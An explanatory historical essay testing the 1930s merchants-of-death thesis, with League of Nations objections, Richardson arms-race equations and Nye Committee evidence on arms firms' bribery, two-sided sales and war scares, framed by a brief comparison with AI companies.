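# The merchants-of-death thesis and AI companies: do private firms drive arms races?

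## The charge against private arms makers and how it can be tested

The merchants-of-death thesis is the claim that private arms makers, seeking profit, cause or worsen arms races and wars. It had its largest following in the 1930s, when many people in the United States and Britain believed that companies such as Vickers, Krupp and Du Pont had helped cause the First World War and were preparing the next one. A US Senate committee under Gerald Nye and a British Royal Commission each investigated the charge, and historians have kept testing it in company and government archives. Artificial intelligence has revived the question because some AI companies sell to armed forces, lobby governments over subsidies and chip exports, and speak of a race with China.

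An arms race is a build-up in which two or more states each arm partly because the others do. A navy may also grow because a shipyard town needs work, or because someone has persuaded ministers that the rival is further ahead than it is. Arms makers could have contributed to either kind of growth without having caused the rivalry.

### State arsenals and private firms

Governments had long made weapons in state arsenals, which are factories that a government owns and runs, like Britain's at Woolwich or the US Army's at Springfield. Private firms made weapons too, and most of them were steelmakers, shipbuilders or chemical companies that had moved into the business. Britain had Vickers and Armstrong, which merged their arms businesses in 1927 as Vickers-Armstrongs. Germany had Krupp, France had Schneider, and Czechoslovakia inherited Skoda from the Austrian empire. In the United States, Du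 Pont made explosives and Electric Boat built submarines.

The British weekly The Spectator observed in *Arms Traffic Scandals* that hardly any firm anywhere produced only munitions, though much ordinary factory equipment could be switched to making them when needed. Vickers, for example, also sold sewing machines and golf clubs. But its chairman, Sir Herbert Lawrence, said the company relied "very largely" on arms orders for its existence, according to *Arms and the Men* (1934), a long exposé in the American business magazine Fortune.

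Exports mattered so much because governments buy few arms in peacetime. A government wants factories that could supply a war, but it may not need them for twenty years, and an idle arsenal costs money every year. In the bargain Fortune described, the state leaves the plant in private hands, the firm keeps it "oiled and humming" with foreign orders, and the state has it ready when war comes. The Spectator likewise argued that if private firms had no foreign orders, the home government would feel obliged to expand its own arsenals enormously.

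Fortune's figures give an idea of the scale, though the magazine admitted how little European firms disclosed. Krupp had supplied fifty-two countries before 1914. Skoda exported 40 per cent of its output, worth about $30 million a year. Vickers-Armstrongs insured its profits with the Sun Insurance Office, which would contribute up to £200,000 if they fell below £900,000 in any of the five years to 1932. Fortune presented this as a measure of how much profit the firm thought it was due, but it is at least as good a sign of how unsteady the orders were.

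So the export trade benefited the home state as well as the shareholders, which weakens any account that blames the firms and treats governments as innocent. Even some governments that wanted to abolish private manufacture acknowledged their part in the trade. In the League of Nations' *Progress Report to the General Commission* (1933), the Danish, French, Polish and Spanish delegations noted that a private factory exported arms only with the consent of the government in whose territory it operated.

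### Article 8 and the accusations of 1921

The charge entered international law in 1919 with the Covenant, the founding treaty of the League of Nations. In Article 8, the members agreed that the private manufacture of munitions "is open to grave objections". They asked the League's Council to advise on how to prevent its "evil effects" while considering the needs of members that could not make their own arms.

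The treaty did not specify the evil effects. In September 1921 the League's Temporary Mixed Commission, which studied disarmament, drew up a list of six objections to private manufacture:

1. Arms firms had fomented war scares and persuaded their countries to adopt warlike policies and arm more heavily.
2. They had tried to bribe officials at home and abroad.
3. They had spread false reports about other countries' military and naval programmes, to stimulate spending.
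4. They had sought to influence public opinion by controlling newspapers, including foreign ones.
5. They had organised international rings that sharpened the arms race by playing one country off against another.
6. They had organised international trusts that raised the prices governments paid.

The objections about bribery, false reports, newspapers, rings and trusts appear in a 1924 minority report, reprinted in the League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932). The wording on war scares comes from a later secondary source, Shah's *Military Propaganda for Arms Sales*.

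The list recorded allegations, but campaigners came to treat them as findings. Even the four members who signed the 1924 minority report, who wanted to prohibit private manufacture outright, described the points as objections that people had raised. Two years later Godfrey Locker-Lampson, a junior Foreign Office minister, told the House of Commons that the commission had tabulated objections and given no opinion on their force (Hansard, 1926). Yet by 1933 the four delegations that favoured abolition were quoting the same points to the Disarmament Conference as examples of the evil effects of private manufacture, without indicating that they were allegations.

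A widely circulated British pamphlet, *The Secret International*, went further and presented all six as the commission's conclusions. When an MP asked for the names of the firm and the officials in the bribery charge, the Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that he could find no reference to any evidence in the 1921 report. He said the commission had set out considerations on both sides and declared itself unable to recommend either abolition or any particular form of control (Hansard, 1934). Simon may not have been impartial, since Fortune listed him among the recent shareholders in Vickers or its allied companies and reported that he had sold his shares only the year before. But the wording of the 1924 minority supports his account, even though they had every reason to make the list sound stronger.

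The six accusations are therefore weak evidence, though they are a good record of what people alleged by 1921. A more direct complaint came from Latvia, a small state that bought its arms abroad. In reply to a League enquiry in 1926, the Latvian government wrote that firms encouraged competition between neighbouring states to win sales, sold outdated weapons and then offered improved ones, and acted together to keep prices high. The complaint has some weight because Latvia was describing its own experience as a customer, but the passage that the delegations quoted in 1933 doesn't name any firm or sale.

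### The exposés of 1934

By the early 1930s, such accusations had become a genre. The British socialist Fenner Brockway published *The Bloody Traffic*, which, according to the newspaper notice *Armament Firms*, accused the firms of forming a ring, forcing up prices, arming countries hostile to their own and lying about other nations' preparations. The historian T. Hunt Tooley places the peak of the American campaign against the "war system" in these years.

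Two publications brought the charge to a mass readership in 1934. One was an article in the March issue of Fortune, which reduced the arms trade to two axioms, prolong war and disturb peace, and told the story through the men who owned the mines, foundries and banks. The article denied that any single "Armament Ring" existed, but then described a "huge and subversive force" behind the arming and counter-arming of nations.

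Their evidence varied in quality. Near the start they stated flatly that Skoda, under French control, had contributed millions of marks to Hitler's campaign. Several pages later they conceded that they lacked documentary proof for the French side of the story, and relied on the fact that Hitler, in a libel suit, had never directly denied taking the money. Time's *International Munitions Men*, from the same publishing house, stated as fact that Skoda directors had helped pay for Hitler's rise. The two magazines are therefore not independent sources for the claim.

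The other publication, *The Merchants of Death* (Engelbrecht and Hanighen, 1934), gave the thesis its usual name and traced the industry's history firm by firm. Engelbrecht taught at the University of Chicago and Hanighen was a journalist. The Book-of-the-Month Club sponsored the book (Time, 1934). By the mid-1930s the Veterans of Foreign Wars, the American Federation of Labor and the Hearst newspapers all accepted the thesis to some degree, according to the history site Bunk. In May 1934 Du Pont broke off talks with European gunpowder makers because, its officials wrote, a formal agreement would lead to accusations that the firms had joined together to foment wars. The episode is some evidence of how strong public feeling was, but it also shows that the firms had been discussing an agreement.

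*Merchants of Death* called the arms merchants "a growing menace to world peace", but its argument was milder than its title. It denied that arms makers were the only cause of American entry into the war. "The war system created the arms industry", it said, and it saw nationalism and militarism as the root of the trouble. In a passage that the Waipa Post, a New Zealand newspaper, printed as *The Way Out* (1934), it predicted that dealing with the arms makers in isolation, whether by nationalisation or by international control, was almost certain to fail.

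Later summaries often lose the distinction. According to the introduction to an excerpt in CFR Education's *Primary Sources from the Interwar Neutrality Debate*, the book argues that arms makers and bankers manipulated the United States into the war. A reviewer in *The Spectator* (1934) read the book more closely. He admired its mass of names and figures but thought it contained the material for an argument rather than the argument itself.

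### Five claims, and two ways of holding them

The thesis bundles together accusations that need different evidence. It helps to take them as five claims:

1. Firms spread war scares. A war scare is a burst of public alarm about a rival's preparations, whether true or false, that raises demand for arms.
2. Firms sell to both sides of a rivalry or a war.
3. Firms buy influence over officials and the press.
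4. Firms obstruct agreements to limit arms.
5. The firms' profits draw states into war.

Critics in 1934 had an example of each practice. On sales to both sides, Fortune reported that the salesman Sir Basil Zaharoff had sold Greece a submarine, then used that sale to frighten Turkey into buying two. On bribery, it reported that Skoda's agent in Romania had distributed more than a billion lei, close to $10 million, among officials, officers, their wives and their mistresses. On influence over the press, François de Wendel, president of the French iron and steel makers' association, held a majority interest in one Paris newspaper and shared control of several others.

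The 1921 list does not include obstructing arms limitation, probably because the great disarmament conferences had not yet met. This became a standard charge after the American lobbyist William Shearer boasted of wrecking the 1927 Geneva naval conference, though his boast is weak evidence that he did. The claim about profits and war drew mainly on the American case, in which a neutral country gained a stake in one side's victory by selling to it and lending it money.

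One of the 1921 accusations, that arms firms formed international rings, fits poorly with the claim that they drive arms races. An arms ring, in the ordinary sense, is an agreement among arms firms, often from several countries, to fix prices or divide markets. Such a ring cheats the taxpayer, but a government with a fixed budget buys fewer guns when each one costs more, so price-fixing alone would slow a race. The ring adds to a race only if it also plays one buyer off against another, as the League's list alleged.

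Anyone who accepts some or all of the five claims still has to say how much they explain. In the sole-cause version, a particular race or war would not have happened without the firms. In the contributing-cause version, the firms made an existing rivalry larger, faster or harder to settle. Engelbrecht and Hanighen held something like the contributing-cause version. Their opponents found the sole-cause version easier to attack, as Sir Herbert Lawrence did at a Vickers annual meeting when he dismissed the "imaginative picture" of firms stirring up strife to bring about war. *Armaments and War*, in The Spectator, accepted his denial for British firms but was much less sure that no firm anywhere created scares to stimulate demand.

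Both versions differ from the moral complaint, often made alongside them, that it is wrong to profit from death. Fortune opened with this complaint, estimating that killing a soldier in the World War cost about $25,000, much of which went to the arms maker as profit. The complaint may be sound, but it would be equally sound if governments had decided on their purchases alone and the firms had only filled the orders, so it is not evidence about whether the firms caused anything.

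### The counterfactual test

What would the states have bought, and done, without the firms' efforts? That is the test for all five claims.

Suppose an admiralty intends to order six battleships, but orders eight after a shipbuilder gives it an exaggerated report of the rival's programme. The firm has added two ships to the race, even though shipbuilders profit on all eight. If the rival state responds by ordering one more ship, the firm is responsible for that one too. If the newspapers and the opposition were already demanding eight before the report arrived, the firm's share of the responsibility falls towards zero. The sole-cause version, in which there would have been no competitive building without the shipbuilder, is a far stronger claim and needs far stronger evidence.

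Profit from an arms race does not prove that a firm caused it. Tension between two states brings arms makers orders and profits even if they did nothing to create it. Fortune quoted the French economist Delaisi as saying that arms are the only trade in which an order for one competitor increases the orders of its rivals. He was right about the incentive, and it is a reason for suspicion. But makers on both sides would also prosper in a race that governments had started by themselves, so their joint prosperity does not show who started it. The four delegations at Geneva made a similar leap in 1933. They reasoned that private capital seeks a return, that arms firms therefore need constantly rising demand, and that only strained international relations can sustain it. Even if all of that is true, it shows only that firms would gain from tension, not that they created any.

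The phrase "without the firms' efforts" also needs care, because it is easy to substitute a different comparison. The arms makers' favourite defence was that if they did not supply the demand, someone else would. Fortune called this "perfectly true". It may well be true of one firm acting alone, but it doesn't clear the industry, since if every firm stopped spreading alarm, no competitor would be left to spread it. The defence also addresses only supply, while most of the charge is about creating demand.

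Removing private ownership is a different comparison, because the delegations that proposed it expected many of the same factories to carry on under the state. Fortune argued that a state without an export trade would have to manufacture a great deal for itself to keep its plant ready for war. If so, a country could drop its private arms makers and end up with more weapons at home. The Soviet Union had no private arms industry, yet it built one of the largest armies of the 1930s. This is evidence against the claim that arms races need private firms, but it doesn't show how much the firms added to races where they existed.

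The test is harder to apply to what states did than to purchases, which can at least be counted. Fortune's most dramatic story concerns the iron mines of Briey in Lorraine, which gave France some 70 per cent of its ore before 1914. Germany captured them, and together with neighbouring mines they supplied about three-quarters of the ore that Germany used during the war. They lay within French range for a long time, but the French army barely shelled them. Pierre-Étienne Flandin, a deputy who had served there as an artillery officer, testified that the guns had orders not to fire on Briey. Fortune concluded that the de Wendels and their fellow industrialists had protected their property, and declared the proof beyond question.

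But the same article gives a rival explanation from French headquarters, which said that if it bombarded Briey, the Germans would bombard Dombasle, where France was getting much of its own raw material. Both armies might have held their fire for this reason even if the state had owned every mine. Flandin's testimony establishes that there was an order, but to pass the test, a critic would also need to know who had asked for it and whether the generals would have given it anyway.

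## Theory: how a seller can raise two rivals' arms purchases

In the battleship example, the rival answered two extra ships with one of its own. The first state might then have built another in reply, so to know what a single sale adds to a race, one has to add up the whole chain of replies. The usual tool for this is a pair of equations from Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a Quaker physicist who began describing the causes of war mathematically while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. According to Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, the equations have structured thinking about arms races much as supply and demand have structured thinking about markets.

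### Two states and a salesman

In Richardson's equations, a state's stock of arms grows in response to its rival's stock and to a standing "grievance". A "fatigue" term, which increases with the state's own stock, holds the growth back. When these pressures balance, each state holds a base amount that it would want whatever its rival had, plus some fraction of what its rival has. Call the two stocks x and y, the two base amounts a and b, and the fraction k. For simplicity, let k be the same for both states:

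x = a + ky

y = b + kx

Adding the two lines gives x + y = a + b + k(x + y). Moving the last term to the left gives (1 − k)(x + y) = a + b, so the total is:

x + y = (a + b)/(1 − k)

Here k lies between 0 and 1. If k is 0, neither state responds to the other's purchases. If k is 1, each purchase provokes an equal one by the other state, so the stocks grow without limit.

Suppose a and b are both 100 and k is 0.5. The total is 200/0.5, or 400, and each state holds 200. A salesman then persuades the first state to add 10 to its base. The second state replies with 5, the first with 2.5, the second with 1.25, and so on. Including the original 10, these additions sum to 20, so the total rises from 400 to 420. If k is 0.8 instead, the states start from a total of 1,000 and the same 10 adds 50.

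How much of this a firm collects depends on whom it supplies:

| Extra sales after the first state adds 10 to its base | k = 0.5 | k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm supplying only the first state | 13.3 | 27.8 |
| Firm supplying only the second state | 6.7 | 22.2 |
| Firm supplying both states | 20 | 50 |

A firm that supplies both sides, as some companies did in the 1930s with the rival Chinese governments at Canton and Nanking, gains most because it is paid for every reply. Its campaign is worth 1 + k times as much as it would be to a firm that supplied only the first state, which approaches double as k approaches 1. A firm that supplies only the second state does quite well without campaigning, as Delaisi's remark about competitors' orders suggests. A company with one good salesman gains most by sending him to the most intense rivalry, because the 10 he adds there leads to more further orders.

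Economists have tried to measure how strongly real states react. Using global data for 1960–99, Collier and Hoeffler estimated in *Military expenditure* that when one country raised its military spending for some outside reason, spending eventually rose by more than twice the initial increase in both that country and its neighbour. In the two-state model, that would require a k of about 0.8. Smith is more cautious, writing that most surveys find only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type, and that the estimates are sensitive to the measure of military spending and the choice of control variables. India and Pakistan had seemed to fit such an equation from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern appeared to break down afterwards, at about the time both became nuclear powers. The k values of 0.5 and 0.8 are therefore safest to treat as illustrations.

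### A rivalry that already exists

All of these results depend on k, which the salesman did nothing to create. If k is 0, his 10 adds only 10 to the total and there is no race. The model can therefore represent the contributing-cause version of the thesis but not the sole-cause version, in which the firm would have to produce the rivalry itself. A firm could still have a large effect by making existing rivals more nervous about each other. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 400 to 500, as much as persuading one state to add 50 to its base.

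The effect of a false report also depends on k. Suppose the firm convinces the first state that its rival holds 20 more than it really does, and the first state goes on overestimating by 20. With k at 0.5, the first state behaves as if its base had risen by 10, and the total rises by 20. With k at 0.8, it behaves as if its base had risen by 16, and the total rises by 80. The rival's real stock then ends up about 36 higher, which is more than the 20 the firm had falsely claimed. A historian who checked the report against the rival's later strength might conclude that the firm had been right, or had even understated the rival's stock.

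In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström studied what a third party can achieve by talk alone. In their game, the leaders of two countries each choose between a hawkish and a dovish action without knowing how averse the other is to aggression. Some leaders would be hawkish or dovish regardless, while moderates choose based on what they expect from the other side. A third party in one country, "the extremist", can only make a public statement. If he is a hawk, his statement can make both leaders more aggressive, but only if each responds to expected aggression with aggression. If fear makes them back down instead, a hawk's statements have no influence. Responding to aggression with aggression resembles a positive k, and the leaders must already have this tendency before the extremist speaks.

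An arms firm that sold to both sides would be less credible than the extremist. The extremist wants his own country to be aggressive and the rival to stay peaceful, so he speaks up only when a provocation would tip his own leader from dovish to hawkish. Because he sometimes stays quiet, the rival learns something when he speaks. A firm that profits from aggression on both sides never has a reason to stay quiet, so its warnings would carry no information. By this reasoning, the firm must either hide its interest or do more than talk, which makes the accusations about newspapers and bribery more important to the thesis.

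### Budgets, refusals and displaced orders

Richardson accounts for cost only through his fatigue term, and later economists have wanted a more rigorous treatment. Levine and Smith (1997), in *The arms trade and the stability of regional arms races*, model two potentially hostile countries that divide their national income between imported arms and consumption. Dunne, García-Alonso and colleagues, in *Military Procurement, Industry Structure and Regional Conflict*, use a similar model for pairs of regional rivals that make no weapons.

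The simplest case is a fixed limit on spending. Let k be 0.5 again, and suppose the second state cannot afford more than 200. It then cannot respond to the first state's extra 10, and the total reaches 410 instead of 420. If the first state is also at its limit, the salesman sells nothing extra unless someone raises the budget. He would then need to persuade the treasury, parliament or the newspapers as well as the admiralty.

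He can, however, win an order at another firm's expense. If the first state buys 10 of his guns and cancels 10 of someone else's, its base is still 100 and the total is still 400. If it cancels only 6, the base rises by 4 and the total by 8. In either case his company books a sale of 10, and he can truthfully write home that his efforts secured it. So a company's letters may prove that a campaign won an order without showing that it enlarged the race. (The displaced weapons matter too. A submarine bought in place of coastal guns might alarm a neighbour more than the guns would have done, though the two cost the same.)

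The salesman also faces an unusually powerful buyer. Dunne and colleagues describe governments as "the only legitimate customer for major weapons systems". In their model, each producing government decides how many domestic firms to support and may pay them more or less than the world price. If that government refuses to buy a weapon, the firm has no other customer at home. But having one customer also means the firm has few people to persuade, which makes bribery more practical. The model starts from what states decide to buy, so it fits AI developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) less well, because they build before any state has ordered.

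Sellers may also refuse a sale. *The arms trade and arms control* (Levine and Smith, 1995) models an export market with a few suppliers who care about the security consequences of a sale as well as the profits. Such a supplier might turn down an order from a likely enemy. This description fits an exporting state, or a firm under close state control, better than it fits the salesmen in Fortune's exposé.

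The worked example compares only the levels at which the two stocks settle, so it leaves out the time that intelligence, parliamentary debate and factory building take. Faria and Martynyuk (2026) include this delay in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*. They proved that a long enough delay makes the stocks swing up and down instead of settling, even where self-restraint outweighs mutual fear, and that the delay needed is only a third of what an earlier analysis had claimed. In such a race, a burst of orders may be a late response to an old purchase, with no new threat or campaign behind it. Faria and Martynyuk represent propaganda with a "hostility" term, which is where an arms firm's campaign would belong. They assume an upper limit on this term, so their results cannot show how much a campaign might achieve.

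Richardson's equations describe how many arms states buy, but they don't include a decision to go to war. He suggested that runaway growth in arms could lead to war, though Smith points out that in principle it could lead to bankruptcy instead. The model therefore can't support the claim that profits draw states into wars.

### Predictions that archives can check

If firms do raise arms purchases in this way, a government's orders should rise after a firm's campaign even when no new threat has appeared, and its rival's orders should then rise by a smaller amount. If the rival did not respond, the campaign would have sold weapons without feeding a race. The response can come late, so any test should allow for a delay. "Threat" also needs careful definition, because a salesman may alert a government to a real danger. Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous*, asks whether a build-up is a state's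 best way to protect itself or whether a better option was available. A purchase that the state needed anyway would add to its base in the equations just as a useless one would, but it would be a poor example of the harm that the critics of 1934 had in mind.

Firms would also be expected to oppose limits on arms. If a treaty fixed each state at 200, a campaign that would have brought a two-sided supplier 20 in extra sales would bring it nothing. If the treaty fixed them at 150, the supplier would also lose 100 in existing sales. But a firm that had only ever filled the orders it received would lose that 100 too. Opposition to a treaty is therefore evidence of a firm's interest, but little evidence of its influence over purchases. Finding firms that welcomed limits would be more informative, though one would still have to check which weapons the treaty covered, because a submarine builder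 could readily support a limit on battleships.

The model predicts that states without private firms should race less, other things being equal, but not that they should stop racing. In the worked example, abolishing the firm behind the campaign would cut the total from 420 to 400, and the two states would go on reacting to each other as before. A race between two states that owned all their factories would therefore, like the Soviet build-up, count only against the version of the thesis in which private firms are the sole cause. A test of the prediction also has to compare states that private sellers reach with states they don't, because a country with no arms industry of its own, like Latvia in the 1920s, may hear from more salesmen than a country with a large one. The managers of a state arsenal might also campaign for orders, in which case nationalizing a firm would end its dividends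 but not the pressure on the state to buy.

### Why sales figures cannot settle the question

Someone with the complete order books of every company in two rival states could not tell whether a threat or a seller had set off a round of arms purchases. If the first state raises its stock from 200 to 210, it may be because the second state has fortified a disputed border, or because an arms agent has persuaded the war minister to buy 10 more while the border is quiet. In either case, with k at 0.5, the second state's stock then rises to 205, the first state's rises to 212.5, and they settle at about 213 and 207. The firms' sales are the same at every step, and so are their profits if prices are the same.

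Arms profits and arms races could be correlated because sellers' campaigns drive the races, or because of reverse causation, in which threats between rivals lead them to order more arms.

Figures for military spending are no more help. Richardson took the exponential growth in the two European alliances' spending between 1908 and 1914 as support for his equations. But Smith notes that the same growth could come from a military-industrial complex inside each country, with neither side reacting to the other, or from two countries both arming against a third. Firms could be responsible for a good deal of the build-up if they were among the domestic lobbies driving it, but may be responsible for none if a third country drove it. *The econometrics of arms races* (Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou, 2000) devotes much of its survey to this kind of difficulty, including the role of expectations.

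Expectations can make even the order of events misleading. A shipbuilder with friends in the admiralty may hear that new orders are likely and start a newspaper campaign to secure its share. The campaign then comes before the orders without having caused them. Firms also have reason to concentrate on places where rivalry is already intense, so a busy arms agent may be a sign of a coming race rather than a cause of it.

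To separate the two histories, one needs to know what the buyers intended before the firm approached them and what changed their minds. Profits and order books don't record that, but letters, minutes and draft estimates sometimes do. The most useful document would be a general staff's list of what it wanted, dated before the agent's first visit, which could be compared with what the government ordered afterward.

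## The Nye Committee and the arms companies' own papers, 1934–36

Between 1934 and 1936, Senator Nye's committee took many letters from the arms companies' files and printed them, including letters in which agents explained why a government bought submarines. The letters record what salesmen and their head offices thought made governments buy, and the writers weren't expecting outsiders to read them. They contain little about what the buyers had planned before the agent arrived, so they aren't enough to complete the counterfactual test.

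### How the inquiry began and ended

The idea came from Dorothy Detzer, a peace lobbyist and national executive secretary of the American section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, according to the Tri-College Libraries' *Dorothy Detzer Papers*. In 1933 she asked Nye and two other progressive senators, George Norris and Robert La Follette, to start an investigation of the international munitions industry. Nye introduced a resolution on 8 February 1934, according to Spartacus Educational's *Dorothy Detzer*. Detzer later recalled that Norris had recommended Nye for his energy and courage, while admitting that he could be rash.

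Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, wanted to take the profit out of war, and he and Nye combined their proposals into one resolution. The newspaper editor Harvey Ingham credited both senators with it and described it as a call for a "showdown" over the arms makers' activities and war profits. In April the Senate created a committee of seven, and its Democratic majority chose Nye, a Republican, to lead it.

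Neither the Senate nor Nye started from a neutral position. The Nye Committee's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936) reprints the Senate's resolution, which described the commercial motive as "one of the inevitable factors often believed to stimulate and sustain wars". According to the U.S. Senate's *Merchants of Death*, Nye promised that the inquiry would show war and preparation for war to be "a matter of profit for the few".

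The committee could subpoena documents as well as witnesses, and its staff spent the summer of 1934 going through company files. *Time* was sceptical of the method, remarking that the staff had treated nothing as too old or far-fetched to be of use. Public hearings opened on 4 September with Electric Boat, the submarine builder. Over the next 18 months the committee held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses. The testimony and documents filled 39 volumes, according to the Boston Public Library's *Historic Congressional Committee Hearings and Reports*. Naval shipbuilding alone took up 38 days and 4,036 pages.

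The letters also embarrassed the companies' customers. The U.S. State Department's *Representations by certain foreign governments regarding Senate Committee Investigating Munitions Industry* lists documents indicating that Argentina, Peru, Turkey, Mexico and China raised the hearings with Washington within weeks. By February 1936 the committee was withholding the names of some agents, and of the country where they worked, for fear of political repercussions there.

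The inquiry ended after a dispute over the late Woodrow Wilson. In January 1936 the committee was questioning J. P. Morgan & Company, the bank that had arranged much of the Allies' wartime borrowing, when Nye suggested that Wilson had withheld essential information from Congress as it considered declaring war in 1917. Democratic leaders were furious. Senator Carter Glass denounced Nye in the Senate, pounding his desk until his knuckles bled, and the Senate cut off the committee's funding.

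The committee held its last hearings in February 1936 but went on issuing reports. Copies of its main findings often carry the date 24 February, though the committee later said it submitted them on 20 April. All seven senators endorsed the findings but split over whether to recommend public ownership.

### Bribes and the orders they won

Almost every American munitions company that the Nye Committee (1936) investigated had at times given foreign officials or their close friends favours and commissions that amounted to "a form of bribery". The committee accepted that agents in the field were responsible, that they were often matching what foreign competitors offered, and that some company heads apparently hadn't known. The agents also meddled in politics. Federal Laboratories offered its services to the Cuban government and two opposing factions at the same time, and Colt's agent in Peru reported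 that he had helped overthrow the general in charge of ordnance orders.

This is good evidence of corruption, but a bribe may only decide which company wins an order that was coming anyway. The committee argued that bribes also increased orders, because a corrupt official might buy far more arms than his country had held before, and alarmed neighbours would then order more themselves. Evidence from the Colt hearing seemed to fit this argument. The country that had reportedly started arming "out of all proportion" to the rest of South America was also the one whose officials were most susceptible to bribes.

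If that account is right, bribery may have set off one round of an arms race. But the committee didn't name the country in its findings, so a reader can't check whether a border dispute or a change of government came first.

### Selling to both sides

The best-documented South American case is the rivalry between Chile and Peru, which had disputed the provinces of Tacna and Arica since the 1880s. Soon after the First World War, Chile bought a considerable fleet from Vickers, which alarmed Peru, Argentina and Brazil. Vickers then led sales to Chile and Argentina, and Electric Boat led sales to Peru and Brazil. The two companies competed, but Electric Boat's letters also revealed agreements with Vickers and with leading shipbuilders in other countries, according to Papers Past's *Sale of Armaments*, a New Zealand press report of the hearings.

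When discussing how Peru might finance its purchases, Electric Boat's president, Henry Carse, wrote that the weapons would not ensure victory, because the other side was much stronger, and would "tend more to bring conflict to a point" than if Peru bought nothing. The company sold them anyway. The US government, by contrast, withdrew an offer to sell Peru some Navy destroyers because the sale might encourage a war with Chile.

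After Chile and Peru settled their dispute, L. Y. Spear, a vice president of Electric Boat, complained to Charles Craven of Vickers-Armstrongs that the "pernicious activities of our State Department" had "put the brake on armament orders from Peru" by forcing it to resume diplomatic relations with Chile. The letter is damning evidence of Spear's motives, but it also weakens the claim that arms companies alone drive arms races. Electric Boat could profit from the quarrel, but by Spear's own account orders slowed when relations improved, even though the salesmen were still there.

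In China the two customers were rival governments, one at Canton in the south and the other, which foreign powers recognised, at Nanking. Boeing's agent sold ten aircraft to Canton. He reported that Nanking's anger was "more than offset" by the knowledge that Canton had got ahead and would have better equipment. He wrote that the Canton sale was "quite a stimulant to the sale up here". The company replied that the Canton deal was worth completing, if for no other reason, "for the effect it would have on the Nanking Government".

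Boeing's reply matters more than the agent's letter, since an agent has reason to exaggerate the benefits of his own sale. In the reply, the company itself gave the rival's reaction as a reason for selling. In Richardson's equations, Boeing was counting on a positive k. The Nye Committee didn't establish how many aircraft Nanking then bought, or how many it had meant to buy before the Canton sale, so the letters prove the intention but not the size of the effect.

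The evidence for the remaining cases is thinner. When Colombia and Peru clashed over the Amazon town of Leticia in 1932, munitions companies kept each government well informed of what the other planned to buy. After selling Peru a huge order, a Vickers agent supposedly boasted to the Peruvians that he would sell Chile "double the amount, and more modern", but the story comes from a competitor, Colt's agent in Peru.

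During the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay, a company with only a few machine guns to sell could hurry Bolivia into ordering by warning that Paraguay would otherwise buy them. But if the stock really was limited, the warning would have made Bolivia order sooner and left Paraguay with fewer guns, without increasing the two countries' total.

### Alarm at home

American shipbuilders also sold to their own government. While Congress was considering a $617 million naval bill, the president of the Bath Iron Works, a shipyard in Maine, asked the publisher of several newspapers to reprint an alarming story about Japan. The New York Herald Tribune had already published the story and then discredited its Chinese source in an editorial. The publisher printed it, and the shipbuilder thanked him for playing it up.

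The Nye Committee concluded that the episode had led a senator and representatives from Maine to take action over an appropriation bill in 1932. The evidence therefore links a company with money at stake, through a discredited story, to action by members of Congress, but it does not show that the story changed the number of ships ordered. Politicians from Maine also had an obvious reason to support orders for a Maine shipyard, whatever they thought about Japan.

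Du Pont used alarm for a different purpose, to win protection from imports. After the First World War, American chemical companies argued for high tariffs on grounds of national defence. Around the same time, news stories from London and Paris gave the impression that Britain and France were building great poison-gas factories, and a du Pont agent wrote some of them under an assumed name. Such a scare could help the companies win tariffs even if it never brought them an order for gas.

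The shipbuilders sometimes cared more about winning work than about enlarging the navy. When the government's own yards stood to get part of the work under one Navy bill, a Newport News executive favoured killing the whole bill. In 1931 Bath's Washington representative described the East-coast yards arriving the morning after an appropriation passed, ready to "fight for their share of the plunder". They were competing for money Congress had already voted.

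The companies reported profits of between 21.8 and 36.9 per cent on six cruisers, figures the committee lacked the staff to check. The shipyards seemed to know each other's intentions so well that the committee suspected either collusion or "telepathy". But overcharging, like the arms rings' price-fixing, would have tended to slow a naval race rather than feed it.

### William Shearer at Geneva

The shipbuilders secretly paid William Shearer, their most notorious employee, to attend the Geneva naval conference of 1927, where the United States, Britain and Japan were trying to agree on limits for cruisers and other smaller warships. A few months earlier the Navy had given the three largest private yards $53,744,000 of cruiser work, which the committee believed an agreement would have cut substantially.

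Shearer called his campaign "fast and vicious", and reported that the conference's failure had delighted his employers. He claimed that eight 10,000-ton cruisers were under construction because of his activities. He also linked the failure at Geneva to a $740 million programme of 71 ships then before Congress. The companies kept paying him into 1929, and in 1928 and 1929 he promoted a war scare with Britain.

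Shearer had a reason to exaggerate, because in 1929 he sued the shipbuilders for fees he said they still owed him. The conference also faced a large disagreement that he did not cause. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones with heavier guns.

Shearer was not acting for the companies alone, either. He testified that Admiral Pratt had urged him to go to Geneva and that the Navy had given him secret information. The Navy did not deny to the committee that he had held its confidential documents. If the shipbuilders had sent nobody, any naval officers who opposed a treaty could still have resisted one. The affair shows that the companies tried to obstruct an agreement and were pleased when it failed, but it is poor evidence that they caused the failure.

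### Opposition to arms limitation

The committee stated that it had "no record of any munitions company aiding any proposals for limitation of armaments". Some companies had opposed almost all such proposals. When governments discussed controlling the arms trade in 1924, Colt's Belgian licensee suggested "lengthening the controversies" to wear out the bodies dealing with the question. Du Pont's representatives objected to parts of a draft treaty on the traffic in arms. They later judged that the version signed at Geneva in 1925 would cause "some few inconveniences" but wouldn't materially hamper manufacturers.

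Firms that merely filled orders would also have disliked these limits, so the companies' opposition is less telling than the fact that no company supported them. This isn't conclusive, because the committee's staff were looking for evidence against the companies and may have passed over a letter supporting the limits. But the companies had a strong incentive to produce such a letter when they testified.

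The companies' opposition made a difference in some cases but not in others. In 1932–33 President Hoover supported an embargo on arms exports, and the Senate adopted the proposal without opposition. Senator Hiram Bingham then had the bill reconsidered and blocked it, and the munitions companies thanked him. But the War Department had also opposed the embargo.

The committee itself judged that the Washington conference of 1922 stopped a naval race, even though American yards were still completing battleships left over from the war. This is evidence against the companies' power, because the yards' financial interest wasn't enough to prevent a limit that the leading naval powers wanted.

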